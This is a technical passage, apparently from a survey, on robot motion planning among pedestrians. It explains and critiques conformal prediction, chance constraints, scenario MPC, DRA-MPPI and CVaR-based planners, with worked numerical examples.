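In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) put such regions into an MPC planner and proved a safety guarantee. They divide the acceptable miss rate equally among the time steps, using the union bound from the previous section. With a total of 5% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the designer needs at least 399 recorded walks to get a finite radius. If the planner finds a path that avoids every region until the end of the job, that path is safe with at least the chosen probability. The researchers warn that such a plan will be cautious or may not exist, because prediction errors grow with time, so their planner replans as the robot moves. They tested the method in simulation with a mobile robot and with a car at a junction full of pedestrians.

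The coverage figure is an average over possible calibration lists, and a short list can produce a radius whose true coverage is well below the target. With nine errors and a target of 80%, there is a 7% chance that the true coverage is below 60%. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter version that accounts for this variation and calibrates on 1,000 simulated runs. With that many runs, the true coverage typically varies by only about one percentage point.

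The coverage is also an average over people. If four walkers in five go straight on and the region covers 98% of them, it can cover just 58% of those who turn and still reach 90% overall. The people who turn are the ones the robot most needs to predict. A designer can calibrate separately for different groups or places, such as junctions and straight corridors, but each then needs its own list of errors.

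### Why interaction breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, meaning the old errors and the new one are equally likely in any order. Independent walks under the same conditions satisfy this, but successive errors from a single walk generally don't, because a large error will probably be followed by another a moment later.

A deeper problem is that the robot's own reactions change how people behave. Suppose the designer records errors while the robot drives close to people, and then adds the 0.55-metre regions. The robot now swings wider and people respond differently, so the old errors no longer match their behaviour. Recording new errors changes the radius, which changes the robot's path and people's behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative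 Policy Updates*.

Many planners assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues make this assumption and argue that it is roughly true for a car that drives conservatively. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) makes it too, explicitly to keep the coverage guarantee. The assumption is reasonable for a robot crossing a wide lobby but poor for one in a narrow corridor, where somebody has to give way.

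### Widening the regions after a miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, dropped the assumption. Their example is a pedestrian who halts because a robot has come too close. The robot keeps checking its earlier predictions against what people actually did, and adjusts a working miss rate δₜ after each check:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − eₜ)

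Here eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, δ is the target miss rate, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. The radius is the quantile for δₜ instead of δ.

This example uses the same nine errors, with δ at 20% and γ at 0.1, and keeps the list fixed for simplicity. The radius starts at 0.55 metres. A miss lowers the working rate to 12%, which selects the ninth error and raises the radius to 0.90 metres. A second miss lowers the rate to 4% and makes the radius infinite. Each success raises the rate by only two percentage points, so undoing one miss takes four successes.

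Dixit and colleagues prove that average coverage approaches the target over time, whatever people do. For these settings, average coverage over T steps is at least 80% minus 3/T. A ten-second meeting with a step of 0.4 seconds has 25 steps, so the guarantee is only 68%. With γ at 0.01, the bound for the same meeting is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem covers only predictions one step ahead, although the planner also uses predictions further ahead. The researchers tested the method on a drone dodging a flying frisbee, which changes course unexpectedly but, unlike a pedestrian, does not react to the drone.

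Long-run average coverage is a poor guide to coverage at any one moment. A region that is infinite for nine steps and a single point at the tenth has exactly 90% coverage but is useless to a planner. More realistically, the regions may be too wide while people walk steadily and too narrow whenever someone changes direction. Average coverage can match its target even if every miss happens at a blind corner. Gonzales and colleagues make a similar objection to a method that limits only the average violation over time, and argue that robots near people need a guarantee at each step.

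Very wide regions also cause problems. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCoNav* that the adaptive rule's radius repeatedly became infinite when pedestrians' behaviour shifted. They compared that rule with their own, which also accounts for the accumulated excess of misses, in a simulated space 10 metres square with eight pedestrians. With the older rule, the robot reached its goal in 20% of runs and took 59 seconds on average, compared with 100% and 29 seconds with the new one. They ran each rule only ten times, and the robot came too close to someone in one run with the older rule and two with the new one. The results are good evidence that the new rule prevents needless stopping, but they don't show that it is safer.

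### Calibrating for people who react

Since 2025, several groups have tried to calibrate predictions on how people will behave in response to the robot's own plan. Huang and colleagues calibrate inside the planning loop. The robot makes a plan, simulates how people would walk in response, calibrates on those simulated walks and plans again.

The researchers ran 100 simulated cases with ten people each. Fixed calibration on a crowd without a robot covered 85% of predicted paths, two adaptive versions covered 89% and 91%, and the new method covered 93%. All four exceed the theoretical guarantee of 75% for a single person's path over five steps. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 96% to 99% of cases under every method, so better coverage didn't produce fewer failures. The simulated people followed the same rules in the test as in the robot's internal simulation, which the researchers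 acknowledge, and they expect real people to be harder to predict.

Their safety theorem is weaker than it seems. It guarantees a safe plan with probability at least 1 − α × N × T, where α is the miss rate at each step, N is the number of people and T is the number of steps. With α at 5%, ten people and five steps, this bound is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% in the same setting, α would have to be at most 0.1%.

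Binny and Dixit recalibrate between batches of runs instead. They collect errors, move the radius part of the way towards its new value, run the new policy and repeat until the radius settles. Their simulated agents are small vehicles that plan around one another. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Agents and target | Calibration | Missed predictions | Collisions | Success |
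|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at most 15% missed | None | – | 43% | 57% |
| | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, at most 10% missed | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating once gave regions that were far too wide with two agents, which led to deadlocks, and far too narrow with three. Because interaction can push the error either way, a designer can't fix it just by adding a margin. The three-agent runs in which 40% of predictions missed had collisions in only 2.3% of cases. A missed prediction is much less serious than a collision, and any calibration at all prevented most of the collisions. Retraining the predictor in each round gave the best overall results. Without retraining,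 the radius for three agents began to drift again when the researchers continued past the stopping point.

Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only once the radius has settled, so the early rounds have no protection. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a radius known to be safe and shrink it gradually. Before each change of policy, they add a margin for how much people's behaviour could change in response. If r is the current radius, q the radius that the latest data support and κ the strength of the feedback between radius and behaviour, the next radius when q is smaller than r is:

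(q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with five other drones, the radius r started at 8 metres, the first data supported 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after several rounds it settled near 1 metre. The proof that the radius will settle requires κ to be below one-third, so it doesn't cover this test.

The same researchers simulated a car and a pedestrian who shied away from it, with a predictor that ignored this reaction. They aimed for 90% coverage. Calibrating once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage fell almost to zero. The gradual method maintained the target coverage, and its radius settled at about 0.78 metres. Recalibrating without the extra margin also failed at first but recovered once the radius stopped changing.

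This is the strongest guarantee of the group, but it requires a limit on how sharply people respond to a small change in the robot's plan. The simulated pedestrian was designed to have such a limit, but a real person may ignore a robot at 1.1 metres and jump back at 1.0. Nobody has established a limit for hospital patients. The pedestrian study also ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation, which would be slow to do on a ward.

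### People the robot does not see

All of these methods calibrate on people the robot has tracked. If a patient is behind a linen trolley, the robot makes no prediction about them, so it has no error to record and no region to widen. Suganda and Hu note that prediction errors can grow when something blocks the robot's view, but their method, like others, computes errors only for obstacles it can match from one moment to the next. If someone disappears behind a pillar and comes out on the unexpected side, the robot may count them as a new person. The worst errors are then missing from the calibration data, and the measured coverage is too high.

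Tracking software can make this worse. The tracker in *SANDO* deletes anyone it hasn't detected for a set time, whether they have left or are still there but hidden.

Guo and colleagues include missed people in their safety bound. Over a long run, the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most:

δ + r + B + N

Here δ is the target miss rate, r is a start-up term that slowly shrinks to zero, B is the share of steps in which the tracker misses a relevant person, and N is the share in which the robot finds no action it can certify as safe. If δ is 5%, B is 4% and N is 3%, the bound approaches 12%. Better calibration cannot reduce B, and the robot can't measure B while it works because it would have to count people it hasn't seen. The designer has to estimate B in trials with separate sensors, such as ceiling cameras. The bound leaves out errors in the measured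 positions of people the robot does see, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation.

Designers can reduce the danger by having the robot plan for people who might be there. When the robot loses sight of someone, it can keep them in its model and let the region they could be in grow at walking speed. At 1.6 m/s, the region's radius reaches 3.2 metres after two seconds, so a nearby robot soon has to slow down. When the robot approaches a doorway it can't see into, it can act as if someone were about to step out and keep to the speed cap from the section on harm. It would lose time at every open door, including those of empty rooms, unless the hospital installed sensors to detect people round the corner.

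## Planning under a limit on collision probability

A chance constraint caps the probability of a collision. It is easy to state, but it treats light contact and a hard impact the same. The probability is hard to calculate because the robot must do so many times a second and can only forecast how people will move.

### From a probability to a distance

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the planner can turn the limit into a distance. Suppose the forecast of a walker's sideways position has a standard deviation σ of 0.3 metres. The robot then needs an extra clearance of z × σ, where z is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with the permitted probability. The last column shows this clearance plus 0.8 metres, the combined radii of a robot and a person at 0.4 metres each.

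| Limit | z | Extra clearance | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.49 m | 1.29 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.70 m | 1.50 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.93 m | 1.73 m |

In the 2.4-metre corridor of the previous section, the two centres were 1.5 metres apart. The robot can therefore pass under a limit of 5%, can only just pass under 1%, and has to wait under 0.1%. Making the limit 50 times stricter adds only 0.43 metres to the required separation, but this figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve far from its centre.

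People are usually harder to predict along their path than across it. The Gaussian planner that de Groot and colleagues used for comparison handles this by measuring the spread along the line between the robot and the person:

distance ≥ r + z × √(aᵀΣa)

Here r is the sum of the two radii, a is a unit vector along that line, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread in every direction. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres along the walker's path and 0.15 metres across it, a 5% limit adds 0.82 metres of clearance for a robot in front of the walker and 0.25 metres for one alongside. If the robot's position is uncertain too, its variance is added to the walker's.

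This formula slightly overestimates the probability of a collision, because it counts everything beyond a straight line as a collision, although the colliding area is round. For the 5% row of the table, the true probability is about 3.6% if the spread is the same in both directions.

### When the errors are not bell-shaped

Suppose a walker keeps walking straight nine times in ten, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and does something less predictable one time in ten, with a standard deviation of 0.73 metres. The overall standard deviation is still 0.3 metres, so a planner that assumes a bell curve uses the same clearances as before.

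| Stated limit | Clearance | True chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 m | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.70 m | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.93 m | 1.0% |

The loose limit holds, but the strictest one is wrong by a factor of ten. A test at 5% would not reveal the problem.

Real forecasts can fail in much the same way. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) checked neural networks that predict a bell curve for each pedestrian's position. For one network and one recorded scene, the regions that should have contained 39%, 86% and 99% of true positions contained 43%, 67% and 82%. The smallest region was about right, but 18% of positions fell outside the largest, when only 1% should have. This was the worst scene, where the network had too little training data. In the most crowded scene, the 99% region contained 97% of positions.

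The researchers blame the usual training objective, which can reward a network for curves that are too narrow or too wide. Their replacement compares the spread of the errors with the spread that a bell curve implies. It raised the average coverage of the 99% region across four scenes from 89% to 94%. They then gave the forecasts to a planner with a limit on collision probability and ran it among recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the robot. The new training raised the success rate in 10 of 16 pairings of network and scene and lowered it in five. I think this modestly supports calibrating the curve, since the gains were sometimes large but not dependable.

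A designer who doesn't want to assume a particular shape for the error distribution can use Markov's inequality, which requires only the average squared error. The clearance is √(average squared error / collision probability limit). With a root-mean-square error of 0.3 metres, this is 1.34 metres at a limit of 5%, 3 metres at 1% and 9.5 metres at 0.1%, so a robot with a strict limit could not pass anyone indoors. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that uses Markov's inequality to set its margins and updates them from prediction errors as the robot moves.

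Another option is the Gaussian mixture from the previous section. The planner in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses one for each person and adds the risks from different people, which the paper describes as a simple and conservative choice. The planner's limit is soft, meaning that the penalty is almost zero while a plan's risk is below the limit and grows rapidly above it. The robot may therefore still exceed the limit if every alternative scores worse overall.

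### Planning against sampled futures

Scenario methods need only samples from the predictor, not a formula for the distribution. The planner draws many possible futures, each with a path for every person nearby, and looks for a plan that avoids collisions in all of them. The number of samples determines what bound on collision probability the planner can guarantee.

If a plan is fixed before the samples are drawn, avoiding collision in 90 independent samples is enough for 99% confidence that its true collision probability is at most 5%. A plan with a higher probability would avoid all 90 less than 1% of the time, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. But the planner chooses its path after seeing the samples, so it may steer through a gap that exists only because no sample happened to land there.

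De Groot and colleagues correct for this by counting the samples that hold the plan in place, meaning those whose removal would change it. They call this number the support. A plan that needs many samples to hold it in place fits them closely and is riskier. With S samples and a support of n, the bound on collision probability is:

ε = 1 − (β / (S × C(S, n)))^(1 / (S − n))

C(S, n) is the number of ways to choose n samples from S, and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The researchers set β at 1% and allowed a support of up to nine, so a 5% limit required 1,237 samples. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires about 8,150 samples and a 0.1% limit about 108,000. They warn that computation may become excessive at limits of 0.5% or less.

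To run in real time, the planner turns each sampled position into a straight line that the robot must not cross. Most of these lines lie behind others, so the planner can keep at most 20 for each time step and ignore the rest. If the distribution is unbounded, some sampled pedestrian will eventually overlap the robot, and no plan can avoid that collision. The planner may delete such an outlier but must still count it as part of the support, so it has to draw more samples at the start.

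This improves on an earlier version in *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*. There, De Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021) limited the collision probability at each time step separately and needed about 53,000 samples per step for a limit of 1.1%, though they also required far more confidence, with β at one in a million. For bell-shaped errors, they could discard about 95% of the samples before the robot set off, because samples near the centre of the distribution never affect the plan.

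The guarantee covers the predictor's distribution, which the planner samples from, and not the real distribution of people's movements. De Groot and colleagues suggest that recorded walks could replace the predictor's samples and extend the guarantee to real people. That would take over a thousand recordings of people in the situation the robot is facing, and a hospital is unlikely to have them for each corner and doorway. The 99% confidence also applies to each plan separately. At 20 plans a second, the bound by itself would allow one plan every five seconds to exceed the limit.

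In the hardest test, eight simulated pedestrians could turn and cross the robot's path at any step, and each pedestrian's forecast had 21 branches. The Gaussian planner, which applied its margin to every branch, took about 150 milliseconds per plan, too long for a robot that was supposed to replan every 50 milliseconds. The scenario planner took 29 milliseconds, and the collision risk of its plans never exceeded 1.3%.

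The planner still had collisions in 3 of 100 runs, even though it was sampling from the true distribution. They happened when someone began to cross towards the robot. The forecast changed between one plan and the next, no new plan met the constraint, and the robot froze. Limiting the planned risk gives little protection when the planner can't find a plan within the limit.

### Why planned risk falls below the limit

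A planned risk of 1.3% is about a quarter of the 5% that the designer allowed. The gap was wider in a 2021 simulation with six pedestrians, where the risk at the next step never exceeded 0.034%, about one thirty-third of the limit used there. Some of the gap comes from replacing round bodies with straight lines, which enclose more space, and some from allowing for a support of nine when most plans have less. The gap also widens in planners that add up risk over steps, which an earlier section covered.

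A planner that keeps collision risk well below its limit can slow the robot down. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) reports that a scenario planner with a 5% limit produced plans whose highest risk was between 0.9% and 2.3%, depending on the crowd. Among ten pedestrians walking straight, the robot stopped for more than two seconds in 21% of runs.

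Their remedy is to run three copies of the planner at once, with nominal limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. The software then estimates the actual risk of each plan by integrating the forecast over the area where robot and person would overlap. It carries out the least cautious plan whose estimated risk is below 5%, and brakes if there is none. These are the results with ten pedestrians, over 100 runs per row:

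| Pedestrians | Planner | Highest planned risk | Time | Runs with a standstill | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight | 5% limit | 2.1% | 18.9 s | 21% | 0% |
| | 20% limit | 11.1% | 16.4 s | 8% | 3% |
| | Three in parallel | 4.5% | 16.7 s | 10% | 0% |
| May cross | 5% limit | 2.3% | 18.3 s | 13% | 1% |
| | 20% limit | 14.0% | 15.9 s | 8% | 8% |
| | Three in parallel | 4.5% | 16.1 s | 6% | 2% |

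The parallel planner was nearly as fast as the one with the 20% limit and had fewer collisions. It used the 20% copy more than 80% of the time, which shows that the nominal limit describes the actual risk only loosely. In simulation, the full calculation took 75 milliseconds on average, longer than the 50-millisecond interval the researchers had set. The estimated risk is the highest risk of collision with any one person at any one step, so the total over a plan can be larger.

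I am less sure that a designer should want to close the gap. In these simulations the forecasts described the pedestrians correctly, so the unused risk only made the planner more cautious than the limit required. With real people, a planner that aims for 5% and achieves 1.3% has some protection against a wrong forecast, though the designer didn't choose how much. Closing the gap makes sense once the designer has measured the forecast errors and added a deliberate margin for them. Mustafa and colleagues leave biased predictions to future work.

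### Averaging hundreds of trajectories

The planners so far search for one plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead tries out hundreds of random variations on the previous plan and averages them, giving the cheap ones more weight. Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, added collision probability to this method and called the result DRA-MPPI. In each cycle, it:

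1. generates 400 sequences of commands and simulates where each would take the robot over the next four seconds, in 20 steps;
2. estimates the collision probability of every trajectory at every step;
3. adds up the cost of each trajectory, including penalties for risk;
4. averages the 400 sequences and carries out the first command.

A sequence with cost S gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/β), where β now sets how strongly the average is weighted towards low-cost sequences. With β at 1, three sequences with costs of 1, 2 and 10 get weights of about 73%, 27% and 0.01%. Adding a large enough penalty to a sequence's cost therefore removes that sequence from the average almost completely.

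The second step is the expensive one, because 400 trajectories of 20 steps require 8,000 collision probabilities in every cycle. DRA-MPPI saves work by sharing samples. At each step, the 400 simulated robots are fairly close together, so the software draws one rectangle around them all and scatters 20,000 random points in it. It calculates once, for each point, how likely people are to be there. The collision probability of a trajectory is then roughly the average density of people at the points within the robot's reach, multiplied by the area of that circle:

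P ≈ πr² × (average density at the points inside the circle)

This method works for a forecast of any shape. When checked against an exact calculation, it wrongly put the risk below the limit less than 2% of the time.

DRA-MPPI includes two penalties for risk in the cost of a trajectory. A soft penalty grows in proportion to the collision probability, so the planner favours less risk even when the robot is well within the limit. A hard penalty applies whenever the probability exceeds the limit. If every trajectory breaks the limit, the planner still produces a plan, and the penalties steer it towards the least risk and the fewest steps above the limit. A scenario planner in the same position has no solution and brakes. DRA-MPPI also always includes one sequence with zero speed throughout, which helps the robot stop if all the other sequences are bad.

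### A flaw in the joint formula

With several people nearby, the planner needs the chance of hitting at least one of them. For two people who move independently, with separate collision probabilities P₁ and P₂, this is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). The paper gives this formula, but its algorithm applies it to densities at each random point, before averaging over the circle. Densities are not probabilities, since they have units of "per square metre" and can be greater than one.

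For one person the algorithm is still correct, because 1 − (1 − p) is p. It is also nearly correct for people who are well apart, since at most one density is above zero at any given point and the result is P₁ + P₂, which is slightly cautious. The algorithm can fail when two confident forecasts overlap. If each person has a density of 2 per square metre at some point, the formula gives 2 for one person but 1 − (1 − 2)² = 0 for both, so adding the second person removes the calculated risk at that point. The result also depends on the units, because densities per square centimetre would be 10,000 times smaller and the error would almost vanish.

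A round bell curve has a peak density above 2 when its standard deviation is below about 0.28 metres. The noise equation in the paper's main simulation implies a standard deviation of about 0.27 metres at the end of the four-second forecast and less before that. Forecasts this narrow overlap only if people walk very close together, so the mistake hardly matters in a sparse crowd, but it could matter for a nurse walking arm in arm with a patient. The designer can fix it by averaging each person's density over the circle before combining the results.

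### What the limit does not control

DRA-MPPI limits the collision probability at each time step, not over the whole plan. It also cannot guarantee that its plan stays within that limit, because it penalises risky trajectories individually but the robot follows an average of the trajectories. For example, if a person is straight ahead, half of the good trajectories may pass on the left and half on the right, so their average goes through the person.

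Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the robot carries out only the first command of each plan and that the tie between left and right breaks as it gets closer. This is plausible in an open space, where a robot that drives straight for another half-second can still turn. It is less reassuring at 2 metres per second in a narrow corridor, and a walker who sees a robot heading straight for them cannot know that it will turn.

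### Results in simulation and with five people

The researchers compared DRA-MPPI with three other planners in a simulated corridor 6 metres wide, with at least 100 runs per setting and a 5% limit. The simulated pedestrians avoided one another and the robot, but the planners forecast everyone's motion at constant velocity, so the forecasts were somewhat wrong, as they would be in practice. A run succeeded if the robot reached the far end without a collision.

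| Planner | Success, 4 people | Success, 8 people | Success, 12 people | Time, 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA-MPPI | 100% | 98% | 98% | 19.86 s |
| Scenario MPC | 99% | 96% | 96% | 21.34 s |
| Frenét planner | 91% | 82% | 74% | 22.26 s |
| MPPI without risk | 86% | 61% | 43% | 18.98 s |

The Frenét planner generates a set of candidate paths and chooses the one with the lowest objective value, even if that path is dangerous. The scenario planner, by contrast, limits risk over the whole plan.

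With 12 pedestrians, accounting for risk raised MPPI's success rate from 43% to 98% and added less than a second to the time taken. That improvement is convincing, but the lead over scenario MPC is only two runs in a hundred, which is weak evidence of a difference in safety (see the section on testing in simulation). The difference in time is clearer. Trevisan and colleagues explain that the scenario planner kept close to the centre line, got into risky positions and then had to brake. DRA-MPPI's soft penalty keeps it out of such positions, so its advantage may come from that penalty rather than from how it enforces the limit. Scenario MPC took about half as long to compute (61 milliseconds against 114), although the two programs were written in different languages.

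The recorded risks confirm that the limit was not firm. With 12 people, the highest risk in each run averaged 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Since risk cannot be negative, a spread that large means the risk exceeded 10% in at least one run.

The team also ran DRA-MPPI on a real robot for 65 seconds among five people, who walked back and forth across an arena while a motion-capture system tracked them. There were no collisions. The estimated risk averaged 2.3% and peaked at 5.4%, just above the limit. The trial shows that the planner runs in real time among people, but it was far too short to estimate how often collisions would happen.

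Another group got much lower success rates from DRA-MPPI. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a featureless corridor where the robot's estimate of its own position was often uncertain, which DRA-MPPI does not account for. In three increasingly dense crowds, DRA-MPPI succeeded in 86%, 75% and 50% of runs. MPPI that does not account for risk succeeded in 91%, 63% and 48%, so it did better than DRA-MPPI in the sparsest crowd. The group's own planner, which accounts for uncertainty in the robot's position, succeeded in 97%, 91% and 78%.

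These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 98%, because Serfling and colleagues used a different robot and planned only two seconds ahead. Their success rate also measures whether the robot reached its goal, and even in successful runs the robot was sometimes within contact distance of a person. The results still suggest that DRA-MPPI's performance depends heavily on knowing the robot's position, which motion capture supplied in the 65-second trial.

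### When a vaguer forecast looks safer

Designers who distrust a forecast often widen it. This always adds distance when the planner uses a Gaussian margin, but it can reduce distance when the planner calculates collision probability directly. Suppose a robot is heading for the centre of the forecast of a person's position, and the two collide if their centres come within 0.6 metres. If the forecast is a circular Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ metres in each direction, the collision probability is 1 − exp(−0.6² / (2σ²)), which falls as σ grows.

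| Standard deviation of the forecast | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 86% |
| 1 m | 16% |
| 2 m | 4.4% |

With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the plan meets a 5% limit even though the robot is driving at the person's most likely position. The person could be in so many places that the probability of a collision at any one of them is low. Serfling and colleagues call this problem probability dilution, a term from research on satellite collisions. The Gaussian margin from the start of this section would require 3.9 metres between centres, which might stop the robot from moving but would not send it towards anyone.

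They tested it by making their planner's inputs deliberately too confident or too vague. In the densest crowd, the results were:

| Forecast of people | Robot's own position | Success | Travel time | Average predicted risk | Time within contact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too confident | Too confident | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too confident | Too vague | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
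| Too vague | Too confident | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too vague | Too vague | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Widening only the forecast of people made the robot slower and more successful. Widening both made it speed up again, halved the predicted risk and cut the success rate to 67%. In every row, the actual risk was far higher than the planner predicted, and more than 50 times higher when the forecast was too confident. Part of the gap probably comes from the planner's geometry. By the published formulas, the planner checks for people in a square 0.8 metres wide, while the contact count uses a circle 1.6 metres wide. The circle has about three times the area, which is too small a difference to account for a factor of 50.

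A designer can guard against dilution by adding a rule that does not depend on the forecast's spread. For example, the planner that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested limits collision probability but also requires at least 0.8 metres between the robot's centre and each person's predicted position, however uncertain that prediction is.

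## Planning and training with extra weight on bad outcomes

Entropic risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR) account for how bad each outcome is, which a limit on collision probability does not. Engineers can use either measure to score plans against sampled futures while the robot moves, or to train a neural network in simulation beforehand. With planning, a hospital can change the robot's level of caution without retraining, but a trained policy usually needs less computation while the robot is working.

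### Giving bad futures more weight

The planner that Nishimura and colleagues built in 2020, called RSSAC, minimises entropic risk over 30 sampled futures for each person. Each future covers 4.8 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the planner:

1. scores its previous plan and 16 variations on it against the sampled futures, and keeps the best;
2. calculates, for each future, the plan's total cost J and how J would respond to a small change in the robot's motion;
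3. averages these responses, giving each future a weight proportional to exp(σ × J);
4. makes the one brief change in acceleration that reduces the entropic risk fastest.

When σ is 0, all 30 futures have the same weight, 3.3%. Suppose σ is 1, and the plan's cost is 2 in 29 futures and 5 in the one where the walker turns back. That future's weight is then e⁵ / (29 × e² + e⁵), or 41%. If its cost is 10 instead of 5, its weight is 99% and the other 29 hardly matter. This is useful when the sample represents a real danger, but one odd sample can also determine what the robot does.

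The researchers ran the planner 100 times in each of three recorded scenes, with σ at 0 and at 1. The pedestrians' movements were replayed from the recordings, so they could not react to the robot.

| Scene | Pedestrians | Change in spread of minimum distance, σ = 1 | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 16 | −11% | Final distance to goal varied 3.9% more |
| Hotel | 8 | −12% | Final distance to goal varied 2.3% more |
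| University | 95 (36 to 54 at a time) | −24% | Robot could not approach its goal |

The spread here is the standard deviation, over runs, of the robot's closest distance to anyone. A smaller spread makes the clearance more predictable, but it is only indirect evidence of safety, since a robot that came equally close to people in every run would have no spread even if that distance were unsafe. Caution had a drawback in the dense crowd of the university scene, where the robot gave up its progress to avoid people.

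In a simulated crossing with one person, the robot also yielded more often as the risk-aversion parameter σ rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Raising or widening the collision cost made the robot keep a greater distance but had no consistent effect on yielding. This is some evidence that a designer can't get the same behaviour just by raising the penalty for injury, though it comes from one artificial crossing and a few cost settings.

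Nishimura and colleagues then tested a real robot among five people, with five runs per setting. When the forecasts ignored the robot's plan, the robot was unsafe at σ = 0 and too cautious at σ = 1. When the forecasts accounted for the plan, the robot had no collisions at either setting and performed best on average at σ = 1. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26%. The researchers say that entropic risk gives no statistical assurance of safety, and they chose it partly because the planner could calculate it in real time.

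### Averaging the worst futures

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, use CVaR to try to stop a robot from entering a doorway that is clear now but that someone is about to walk into. By the time the danger is obvious, the robot can only brake or collide, so the planner has to compare commands by what may happen a few moments later.

Their planner keeps a short list of ways in which a nearby obstacle might move, such as standing still, keeping its speed, yielding or pushing ahead. It gives each a weight and updates the weights as the obstacle moves. If "keeps its speed" and "yields" start with equal weights, and the latest movement is four times as likely under the first, the weights become 80% and 20%. Every behaviour keeps a small minimum weight, which matters because CVaR ignores anything with a probability of zero. The planner then samples futures from the weighted list and gives each command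 u the score:

score(u) = average progress − λ × CVaR of the risk

The risk of one future is the risk at its most dangerous moment, and λ sets how much progress the robot will give up for safety. Han and Zhu chose CVaR because averaging over all futures can obscure a rare collision, while using only the worst future lets a single extreme sample stop the robot. A safety filter then checks the chosen command and may replace it.

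They tested the planner in two simulated bottlenecks, with 30 runs in each.

| Planner | Success | Collisions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with updated weights and filter | 100% | 0% | 536 ms |
| CVaR with fixed weights and filter | 100% | 0% | 429 ms |
| Average risk with filter | 98.3% | 1.7% | 428 ms |
| CVaR without filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 408 ms |
| Dynamic-window planner | 0% | 100% | 21 ms |

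The most direct test of risk aversion compares CVaR with average risk, and the two differed by one collision in 60 runs. Removing the filter increased collisions far more. The filter wasn't enough by itself, though, because another planner with a similar safety constraint collided in 92% of runs.

Han and Zhu wrote their own imitation of the standard dynamic-window planner, which looks only a short way ahead. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles, they used the maintained version, which succeeded in 96.7% of 30 runs. RCSP succeeded in 80%, and its monitor recorded collisions in 20%. Han and Zhu accept that mature planners are stronger on this benchmark and present RCSP as an addition to them.

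RCSP is also slow. It takes 536 milliseconds to choose a command, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.86 metres in that time. All the tests were in simulation.

### Too few samples in the tail

A planner that averages the worst 5% of 30 samples is averaging one or two of them. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 comes from the true worst 5% of outcomes. The corridor example shows how this affects the robot's decisions. Passing slowly costs 4, or 20 if there is a light contact, which happens 2% of the time. The true CVaR over the worst 5% is 10.4, so the robot should wait, at a cost of 10. A planner with 30 samples that averages the worst two would behave like this:

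| Contacts among 30 samples | Chance | Estimated CVaR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 4 | Pass slowly |
| One | 33% | 12 | Wait |
| Two or more | 12% | 20 | Wait |

The robot makes the wrong choice more than half the time. If it draws new samples for every plan, it may also switch between passing and waiting while nothing in the corridor changes, which the walker would find hard to interpret. With 1,000 samples, the estimate typically varies by about 1.4 either way. That is still too much to tell 10.4 from 10 reliably, although a mistake between two such similar options matters little.

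Han and Zhu prove a limit on this error. With N samples and M candidate commands, the error in CVaR is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

(B / α) × √(log(2M / δ) / (2N))

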